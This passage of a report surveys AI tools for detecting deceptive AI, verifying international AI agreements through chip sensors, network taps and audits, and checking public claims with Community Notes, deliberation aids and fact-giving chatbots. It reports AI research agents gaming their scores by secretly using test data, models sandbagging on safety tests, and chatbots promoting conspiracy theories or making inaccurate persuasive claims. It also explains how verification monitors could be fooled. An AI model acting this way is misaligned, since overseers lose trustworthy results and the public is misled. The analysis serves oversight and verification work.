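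Speeding up may not be enough by itself. Suppose a good method for detecting deceptive AI is 24 months away, but an AI that people would need it for is 18 months away. If extra funding brings the method forward by three months, it still arrives three months late. Delaying the AI by three months would close the rest of the gap. Forethought accepts that slowing down risky AI should be part of the overall effort, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up.

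### Four questions to ask about a tool

A funder can use these arguments to ask a few questions before supporting a reasoning tool:

- Does it mainly reveal danger or value? News about danger is usually the safer kind, as in the two-lab game, though it can start a race too.
- Does it help people check things or build things? A tool that finds flaws in a safety argument is usually a better bet than one that suggests how to train a stronger model.
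- Would it still do good if rivals had it? Tools spread, so a tool that helps only while one side has it is a poor investment for anyone who wants to avoid a race.
- Will people notice when it fails? A tool that gives bad advice about the year 2040 may keep its users until then.

Here are rough answers for four possible tools:

| Tool | Danger or value | Checking or building | Good if rivals have it | Visible failures |
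|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests for deceptive AI | Danger | Checking | Yes | Only partly, since a deceptive model might pass |
| Forecasts of events in the next few months | Both | Some of each | Mostly | Yes |
| Private estimates of what a military lead in AI is worth | Value | Neither | No | No |
| An AI that picks promising AI experiments | Value | Building | No | Slowly |

Changing a tool's design can change the answers. Because Chen and colleagues' agents were trying to raise a score, they could easily have produced methods that only seemed to work. But the researchers had other AI systems read the agents' code, and found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others had secretly used test data. These monitors may have missed subtler cheating, but without them the researchers would have been much less likely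 to find any.

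## Tools for verifying what AI developers and states are doing

A government that learns how dangerous AI is has a reason to slow down, but it still doesn't know whether its rival will slow down too. It can find out through verification, which means independently checking that another party is doing what it says. Verification matters most when two rivals would both rather hold back than race but don't trust each other.

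In the earlier stag hunt, each lab is careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful too. Suppose each is only 70% sure, so both race. If they could check each other with a test that every careful lab passes and three-quarters of reckless labs fail, a rival that passed would have a 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25), or about 90%, chance of being careful. If both passed, both could then hold back without learning anything new about AI.

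Verifying how fast a rival is going makes no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each lab goes fast whatever its rival does. It can help if the labs keep adjusting their speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, because a lab that detects its rival speeding up can respond sooner.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four claims that a government would have to check:

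- The other side's declared models and their outputs really came from the declared data and code.
- Those models have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test.
- The other side's known data centres did no undeclared work.
- The other side has no hidden data centres.

A cheater will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations at known sites but only 20% at hidden ones, a sensible cheater will build a hidden site, so the inspectors' real chance of catching the violation is 20%.

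### Tests and audits of unreleased models

Companies use their newest models internally for months, so outsiders can't judge a company's progress from the products it sells. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to share unreleased models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests them for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The government can then learn what each model can do without rivals learning it too. But a company could submit a weaker version or withhold a model, and a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

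Auditors can look for a model missing from a company's reports by comparing those reports with its computing records and interviewing its staff. The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Two members of Congress released a draft bill in June that would require outside audits of frontier developers (Mintz, 2026).

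Most auditors depend on the records that a company shows them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice inspections, tests that destroy sample chips to see what is inside, and continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. The scale's creators consider that level not yet feasible, so today's audits are much better at finding carelessness than at catching a company determined to deceive them.

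### Watching the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count and watch than ideas. One method checks a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied the chip's secret key. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version of this system would cost less than $1 million over several years and need a few dozen servers.

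Checking what a chip is doing takes more than knowing its location. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor that measures the electric current flowing into a chip. The sensor has no access to the model or its data. Kimpson first recorded the current while an Nvidia H200 chip ran a finished model or sat idle, the two permitted activities, and then used software to flag anything that looked different. The system detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among the permitted activities, usually within about three seconds.

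Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and the system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A single false alarm gives only a rough idea of the rate, but at that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips or accept slower detection.

The recordings of permitted work are a weak point. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recordings, the system can learn to treat training as normal. It then fails to flag hidden training, and the inspectors have no sign that anything is wrong.

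A company could also obey a rule against training while using its existing models to search for better training methods, then move ahead quickly once the rule ended. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines the harder problem of verifying limits on research itself, and warns that work on verification could also show people how to evade those limits.

### Finding hidden data centres

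Sensors are no use at a site that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre can be before it becomes hard to find. Size is measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment usually stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

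These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. Sales records help to limit the possibilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million of the world's approximately 20 million AI chips have no traceable owner. The figure of 10,000 rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

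A hidden site with 10,000 chips may train models too slowly to matter. If a training run takes 100,000 chips three months, 10,000 similar chips would need about 30 months. But if researchers found a method that needed only a tenth of the computing power, the hidden site could finish in three months. Checks on hardware therefore become less reliable as AI research advances, even if nobody builds another secret data centre.

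### Reporting only the agreed facts

An AI company would not let a rival read its training code, and a government might refuse to show a foreign inspector how its military uses AI. Confidential monitoring tries to avoid this problem by having a trusted system examine the secret material and report only the facts that the parties have agreed to disclose. Researchers also call this structured transparency.

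In Forethought's version, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads one organisation's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and gives both sides the answers and an assessment of how good its access was. Its operator then deletes the data. Forethought considers the most useful versions technically difficult because they need very high reliability, so it suggests starting with legal, financial and supply-chain audits. A cheater could feed the auditor convincing fake records, so one of Forethought's proposed first projects is a system that tries to detect whether its surroundings are fake.

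*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a method that relies less on anyone's judgement. It has four steps:

- Devices on the network cables, called network taps, copy the data passing between chips and turn it into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone changes the data, but doesn't reveal what the data are.
- The inspecting country receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
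- Later, the inspecting country picks some hashes at random, and the owner must enter the matching data into a sealed computer system at the site.
- That system confirms that the data match the hashes and gives an agreed answer, such as whether the work used an approved model.

Random checks work well against repeated cheating. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rules, checking 3,000 random jobs gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation. This is true however many jobs the data centre runs, but it assumes that every job passes through a tap and that the software detects every violation in the jobs it checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related design but excludes hidden data centres from its scope.

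Both countries must also trust the equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre that can analyse secret data without letting either side see it. It favours simple monitoring devices outside the AI chips over new features inside them. A leading AI chip is too complex to check completely without destroying it, so a country could never be sure that a new feature had no hidden purpose.

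### What works now

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought external devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. The table combines their assessment with those of Baker and colleagues and of Ansari, and with results from later tests.

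| Method | What outsiders learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | What the submitted models can do | In use in the United States |
| Inspections of data centres | What equipment is there | Possible now, if the owner allows access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Whatever people reveal | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Possible soon on some existing chips |
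| Current sensors and network taps | What work the chips are doing | Small tests and pilots |
| New meters inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | 5.5 to 8 years before they are widespread |

The meters would arrive far too late for the danger Amodei described in September, which he thought might be 6 to 12 months away. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries can often make up for missing technology with more access, such as physical inspections. Two governments that were frightened enough could put guards in each other's data centres, or switch off chips whose work they couldn't check.

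Engineers have begun to build verification devices. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which puts network taps on a rack of H200 chips and repeats some of their work to see whether the results match. A government-funded team is trying to defeat equipment made by another company, Lucid Computing. The team controls the test plan and publishes any failures, so its results are more trustworthy than a developer's own demonstration. But Cankaya warns in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers still have to find out whether they can split off the optical signals without weakening them too much, and whether factories can make enough taps.

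Cost estimates are also preliminary. The working draft aims to keep the cost below 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally below 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these targets.

### What faster detection buys

Suppose a country that breaks an agreement gains one month of lead for every month it goes undetected. If inspectors take up to six months to find a violation, the country can gain at most six months of lead before they catch it. Cutting the maximum detection time to one month would reduce that lead to one month.

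How much this helps depends on how decisive a lead is. In Gan's main example, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 2.5. If AI were about to improve itself very quickly, a year's lead might multiply them by 1,000. The table shows a cheater's chance of winning against one otherwise equal rival.

| Effect of a year's lead on the odds | Chance of winning with a six-month lead | Chance of winning with a one-month lead |
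|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 61% | 52% |
| Multiplied by 1,000 | 97% | 64% |

A cheater caught after a month gains almost nothing in the less decisive race but still gains a lot in the more decisive one, even though faster detection removes most of the advantage there.

The other side also needs time to respond. If it takes two months to rule out a technical fault, confront the cheater and restart its own work, the cheater's lead grows to eight months with slow detection and three months with fast detection. Faster detection then cuts the lead to three-eighths instead of a sixth. A cheater whose secret AI sped up its research fivefold could also gain five months of lead in the one month before detection, which would undo nearly all the benefit of detecting it faster.

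Detection can prevent cheating as well as limit it. If a country would gain 10 from successful cheating and lose 30 if caught, cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of being caught is above 25%. But a country has little reason to worry about getting caught if it expects its rival to complain and do nothing.

### How verification can backfire

Some checks reveal a rival's progress as well as whether it is obeying the rules. If testers publish an unreleased model's scores, two competitors could learn that they are almost level, and in a decisive race this can lead both to cut back on safety. A report that a rival has kept to an agreed limit carries less of this risk, but some information about relative strength will still get out. For example, an inventory of chips would show which country has more computing power.

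Inspectors could also learn things that help their own side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four risks of rivals working together on AI safety: the research might make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. The paper's particular concerns about verification are that inspectors could discover weaknesses in a data centre's hardware, and that a country could hide a backdoor in a jointly built device so that it can fake compliance later.

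Bucknall and colleagues still consider verification research one of the easier areas for cooperation. Checking a claim both sides already know about needn't reveal anything else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly over their territory with cameras of an agreed sharpness, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Bucknall and colleagues suggest preventing backdoors by developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. However, they are assessing cooperation on the research, and permanent inspections of a working military data centre would be riskier.

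Attackers could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage or missile strikes. The largest sites are already visible from space, so declaring their locations adds little danger, but disclosing plans of their power supplies and security systems would add more. Harack and colleagues propose research into monitored data centres built in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places. That would protect them from attack, but allowing some secret containers would make forbidden ones harder to recognise.

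False assurance is probably the worst danger. In the stag hunt, a lab that holds back because a check wrongly cleared its rival gets −9, instead of the −5 it would have got by racing. Kimpson's corrupted recordings show how a monitor could wrongly clear a lab. Inspectors can reduce the risk by using several independent methods and testing each on violations they stage themselves, though Kimpson found that testing with ordinary, undisguised training can miss some kinds of corruption.

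False alarms can do harm too. The working draft cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, which led to a war in 2003. An agreement will soon collapse if countries treat every technical fault as cheating, but dismissing every alarm as a fault can let cheaters escape detection. Countries need to agree in advance how to investigate an alarm and how much more each side must reveal at each stage.

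Some tools could also give their owners too much power. The owner of a device that can switch off chips when a country breaks the rules can also switch them off for any other reason. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A country that is behind may ask what it gets for agreeing to stay behind. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models one possible bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology is a similar exchange.

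The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard might doubt that the payments would continue once it had fallen too far behind to resume the race. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. In the model, neither side needs perfect monitoring.

When winning is worth a lot, the bargain works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small, probably because a laggard far behind can't make a believable threat and one close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. The gap between the United States and China might be in the right range today and leave it within months. The leader would also have to choose discoveries to share that don't help the laggard build what it has promised not to build, which is difficult with a technology as general as AI. Safety methods or medical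 applications would be better candidates than more efficient training methods.

### Races in which verification still helps

The case for verification is strongest among the leading American companies. They already know that their race is close, and many of their leaders want to slow down together. Auditors can also enter their buildings under a single country's laws, so even modest checks could give each company enough confidence to try a short pause.

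Verification between the United States and China looks worthwhile if both governments would prefer a joint slowdown to winning a dangerous race, and if training dangerous AI still takes tens of thousands of chips. A first agreement could cover only the largest data centres, with inspectors reporting only whether each side had kept to the rules. Checks won't restrain a government that is determined to win, but they can help the other government find out before it has held back alone for too long.

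Relying on verification becomes much more dangerous once a small hidden site could produce a decisive lead before inspectors found it and governments responded. A country that trusted its inspectors might then be worse off than one that had never slowed down. Governments would have to start tracking chips from the factory well before that point, because a hidden shipping container full of chips is hard to find.

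## Tools for checking claims in public debate

Most people learn about AI from posts, speeches and news reports, and have to judge for themselves what to believe. Several tools could help them test a claim while leaving the conclusion to them. Large experiments support some of these tools, while others are still designs.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Provenance tracing shows where a claim came from. In Forethought's design, software breaks a document into separate claims, follows each one's citations back to the original data, and guesses at links the author left out. It also rates each source, checking for conflicts of interest and circular citations.

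Suppose 20 news articles report that a rival country is a year ahead in AI, and all of them rely on the same anonymous official. Readers may think they have 20 reasons to believe the claim when they have only one. A tool that traced the articles to their source would help readers notice that all 20 could be wrong for the same reason. It wouldn't help if the source looked reliable but was wrong.

Cost may limit how much anyone can check. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which would flag misleading rhetoric in everything a person reads, would cost at least $1, and perhaps hundreds of dollars, per hour of reading. Checking a widely read article once and sharing the result with all its readers would make more sense.

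### Notes that opponents both find helpful

The evidence on Community Notes is much better. It began in January 2021 on Twitter, now X. Contributors write notes and rate each other's. In March 2022, a bridging algorithm replaced majority rule (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). A note now appears only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

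The algorithm gives each rater a number based on their past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that this number closely follows political leaning, although nobody asks raters about their politics. The algorithm then calculates how much of a note's support comes from raters' viewpoints and scores the note on the rest.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Note A gets a "helpful" rating from 90% of the left and 10% of the right, or 74 people in total. Note B gets one from 70% of each side, or 70 people in total. A simple vote would rank Note A first. If both sides count equally, Note A scores 50% and Note B scores 70%, so only Note B would appear if the threshold were 60%. The real algorithm uses a continuous scale of viewpoints and lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

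Community notes reduce sharing once they appear on a post. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post where a note appeared with a weighted mix of similar posts where none did. Posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts once they had a note, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole life, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

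Delay is therefore a serious weakness. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes earned that status a median of 6.2 hours after being written. According to the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), 91% of posts with a proposed note never received a successful one, and accurate notes are less likely to succeed on more polarising subjects. The bridging rule also can't correct a mistake that both sides share, so a false claim about AI that worries everyone equally might never get a note.

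AI has increased the number of notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers in September 2025. Its authors work for SpaceXAI, which runs X and whose own AI wrote 52% of the notes that appeared in June 2026. People still decide which notes appear by rating them, and a note needs about ten ratings to be shown.

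Independent evidence also suggests AI writes good notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Among politically central raters, the AI's notes scored about 10 percentage points higher for helpfulness. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger political leanings, especially those on the right. A smaller share of the AI's notes appeared (13% against 18%), probably because X let AI writers see posts later, so their notes had less time to collect ratings.

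### Scoring people on their records

A track-record tool would show how often a politician, company or commentator has been right. In Forethought's version, AI collects someone's public statements, sorts them into facts, predictions and promises, and checks each against what happened. It scores each subject separately, since someone can be reliable about chips but not about elections. Forethought expects a full assessment to cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

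Scoring someone's accuracy fairly requires many claims. Someone who guesses on 20 even-odds questions has a 25% chance of getting at least 60% right. With 200 questions, that chance falls to about 0.3%. People could also protect their scores by making only obvious predictions or deleting bad ones, so Forethought suggests tracking deletions and how interesting each person's claims are.

Experiments show why people need such records. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI adviser. The researchers had told the adviser which answers to argue for. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, people followed the always-right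 adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

People therefore can't be relied on to notice a bad adviser by talking to it. A published record could give them the feedback they lack, but usually much later than in these experiments, where it took a few minutes.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine finds a statement that a group can accept:

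- Each member writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
- One language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32.
- Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of these predicted votes picks a winner.
- Members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and chooses again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups also ended up less divided. The first statements gave majority and minority views roughly proportional weight, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight.

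AI can also help people think before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of people who reflected with an AI changed how strongly they agreed with a policy, compared with 23.0% who used a static version and 17.4% of a control group. The changes went in similar directions in all three groups, so there was no sign that the AI steered people towards one side.

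The Habermas Machine picks the statement it predicts people will approve of, and none of its steps checks the facts, so a group that starts with a shared mistake could end up more united behind it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A public consultation on AI policy run this way could lose the people whose objections policymakers most need to hear.

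### Whether AI persuades better towards the truth

AI can correct false beliefs that people hold strongly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had most of them discuss it with an AI that argued against it. In the first experiment, average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, which used a newer model, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for people who discussed something unrelated.

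Most of the drop in belief came from the facts the AI presented. When the researchers told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as before. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could have missed modest differences between the successful versions, but it gives designers little reason to build a fact-checker to persuade people rather than inform them.

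False evidence can also change people's beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI argued either for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief in the first three experiments.

| AI model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
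|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Honest persuasion had no clear advantage over dishonest persuasion until the researchers required accuracy. That requirement barely weakened the honest persuader but removed most of the dishonest one's effect. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

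Training or instructing AI to be more persuasive can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy they tested. But with one version of GPT-4o, the same instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

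The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Developers could therefore require accuracy without making an adviser much less persuasive. They should avoid rewarding a fact-checker for how much it changes people's beliefs, because that would favour making many claims, whether or not they were true.

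But checking each claim separately isn't enough. Even in the conversations where standard GPT-4o's claims were most accurate, it raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 11.5 points. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. A better test, which Finnveden proposes in his essay for Forethought, is whether people answer questions about a subject more accurately after discussing related topics with the AI.

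### The tools and the four routes to harm

In this table, "measured" means that experiments or platform data support the judgement, and "argued" means that it rests on reasoning.

| Tool | Racing | Faster AI research | Shared error | Unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance tracing | Could expose a false alarm or confirm a real rival's lead (argued) | Helps researchers find solid results (argued) | Reveals when many reports share one source (argued) | Small risk if the records are public (argued) |
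| Community Notes | Little effect (argued) | Little effect (argued) | Slows the spread of posts with notes (measured), but misses mistakes both sides share (argued) | Free to readers, but one company's AI writes half the notes (measured) |
| Track-record scoring | Makes good forecasts more believable, whether alarming or calming (argued) | Could show labs whose predictions to trust (argued) | Feedback reduces reliance on a bad adviser (measured) | Small risk if the scores are public (argued) |
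| AI-assisted deliberation | Could unite people behind restraint or behind racing (argued) | Little effect (argued) | Brings views together (measured), including wrong ones (argued) | Gives organisers power over the summary (argued) |
| Fact-giving chatbots | Could argue for either (argued) | Little effect (argued) | Can correct or spread false beliefs (measured) | AI out-persuades human experts (measured) |

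The judgements about racing and AI research all rest on argument, because none of these experiments tracked the tools' effects on AI companies or governments. The tools still look safer than most, because they mainly help people check claims and most of them would still do good if a rival had them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots shifted people's views on policy by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The chatbots' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the chatbots had to write at human length and speed. A campaign with unlimited access to strong AI could therefore overwhelm one that has better arguments but only human volunteers.

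### Keeping the checker honest

Whoever runs a popular checker can influence what millions of people believe. SpaceXAI sets the rules of Community Notes, owns the platform and operates the largest AI note writer. It has limited its power by making the ratings and the scoring code public. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran the official code on the whole history of ratings up to May 2026. Outsiders can therefore catch the company if it shows notes that its published rules would reject, though they can't stop it changing the rules.

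Deliberation tools need the same openness, since whoever summarises thousands of opinions can quietly drop the awkward ones. *Agora* (2026) describes this as an excessive concentration of interpretive power. Organisers could publish the original opinions with the summary, so that a rival group could write its own summary and compare the two.

A dominant checker can also spread its own mistakes. In June 2026, Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a successful note had no note proposed by a person. They suggest that contributors saw a good AI note and had nothing to add, but if the AI had missed something, no person had written an alternative. Rival AI writers would help, particularly if they used different models and sources. But of 65 accounts that applied to write AI notes, only 19 were still active, and several belonged to X's own writer. Finnveden recommends that institutions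 with different political affiliations check the same AI, so that most people have at least one checker they trust.

Showing a checker's reasoning is only a limited safeguard. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which deliberately misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones. A link to the exact sentence or figure behind a verdict is more useful than a fluent paragraph defending the verdict, because readers can check the source themselves.

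Users may trust a checker even when it misleads them. In the first conspiracy experiment with GPT-4o, people's trust in AI rose more after the model argued for the theory than after it argued against it. Good reviews from users are therefore poor evidence that a checker is honest. Its operator could instead have outsiders re-examine a random sample of its verdicts and publish every mistake. If 4% of the verdicts were wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 20 mistakes, enough for users to see where the checker tends to fail.

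It could also send a correction to everyone who saw a wrong verdict. When the researchers in that experiment told people that the AI had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Those corrections came minutes after the false claims, in a conversation people had already agreed to have. A correction that arrives weeks later in a crowded inbox would probably do much less.
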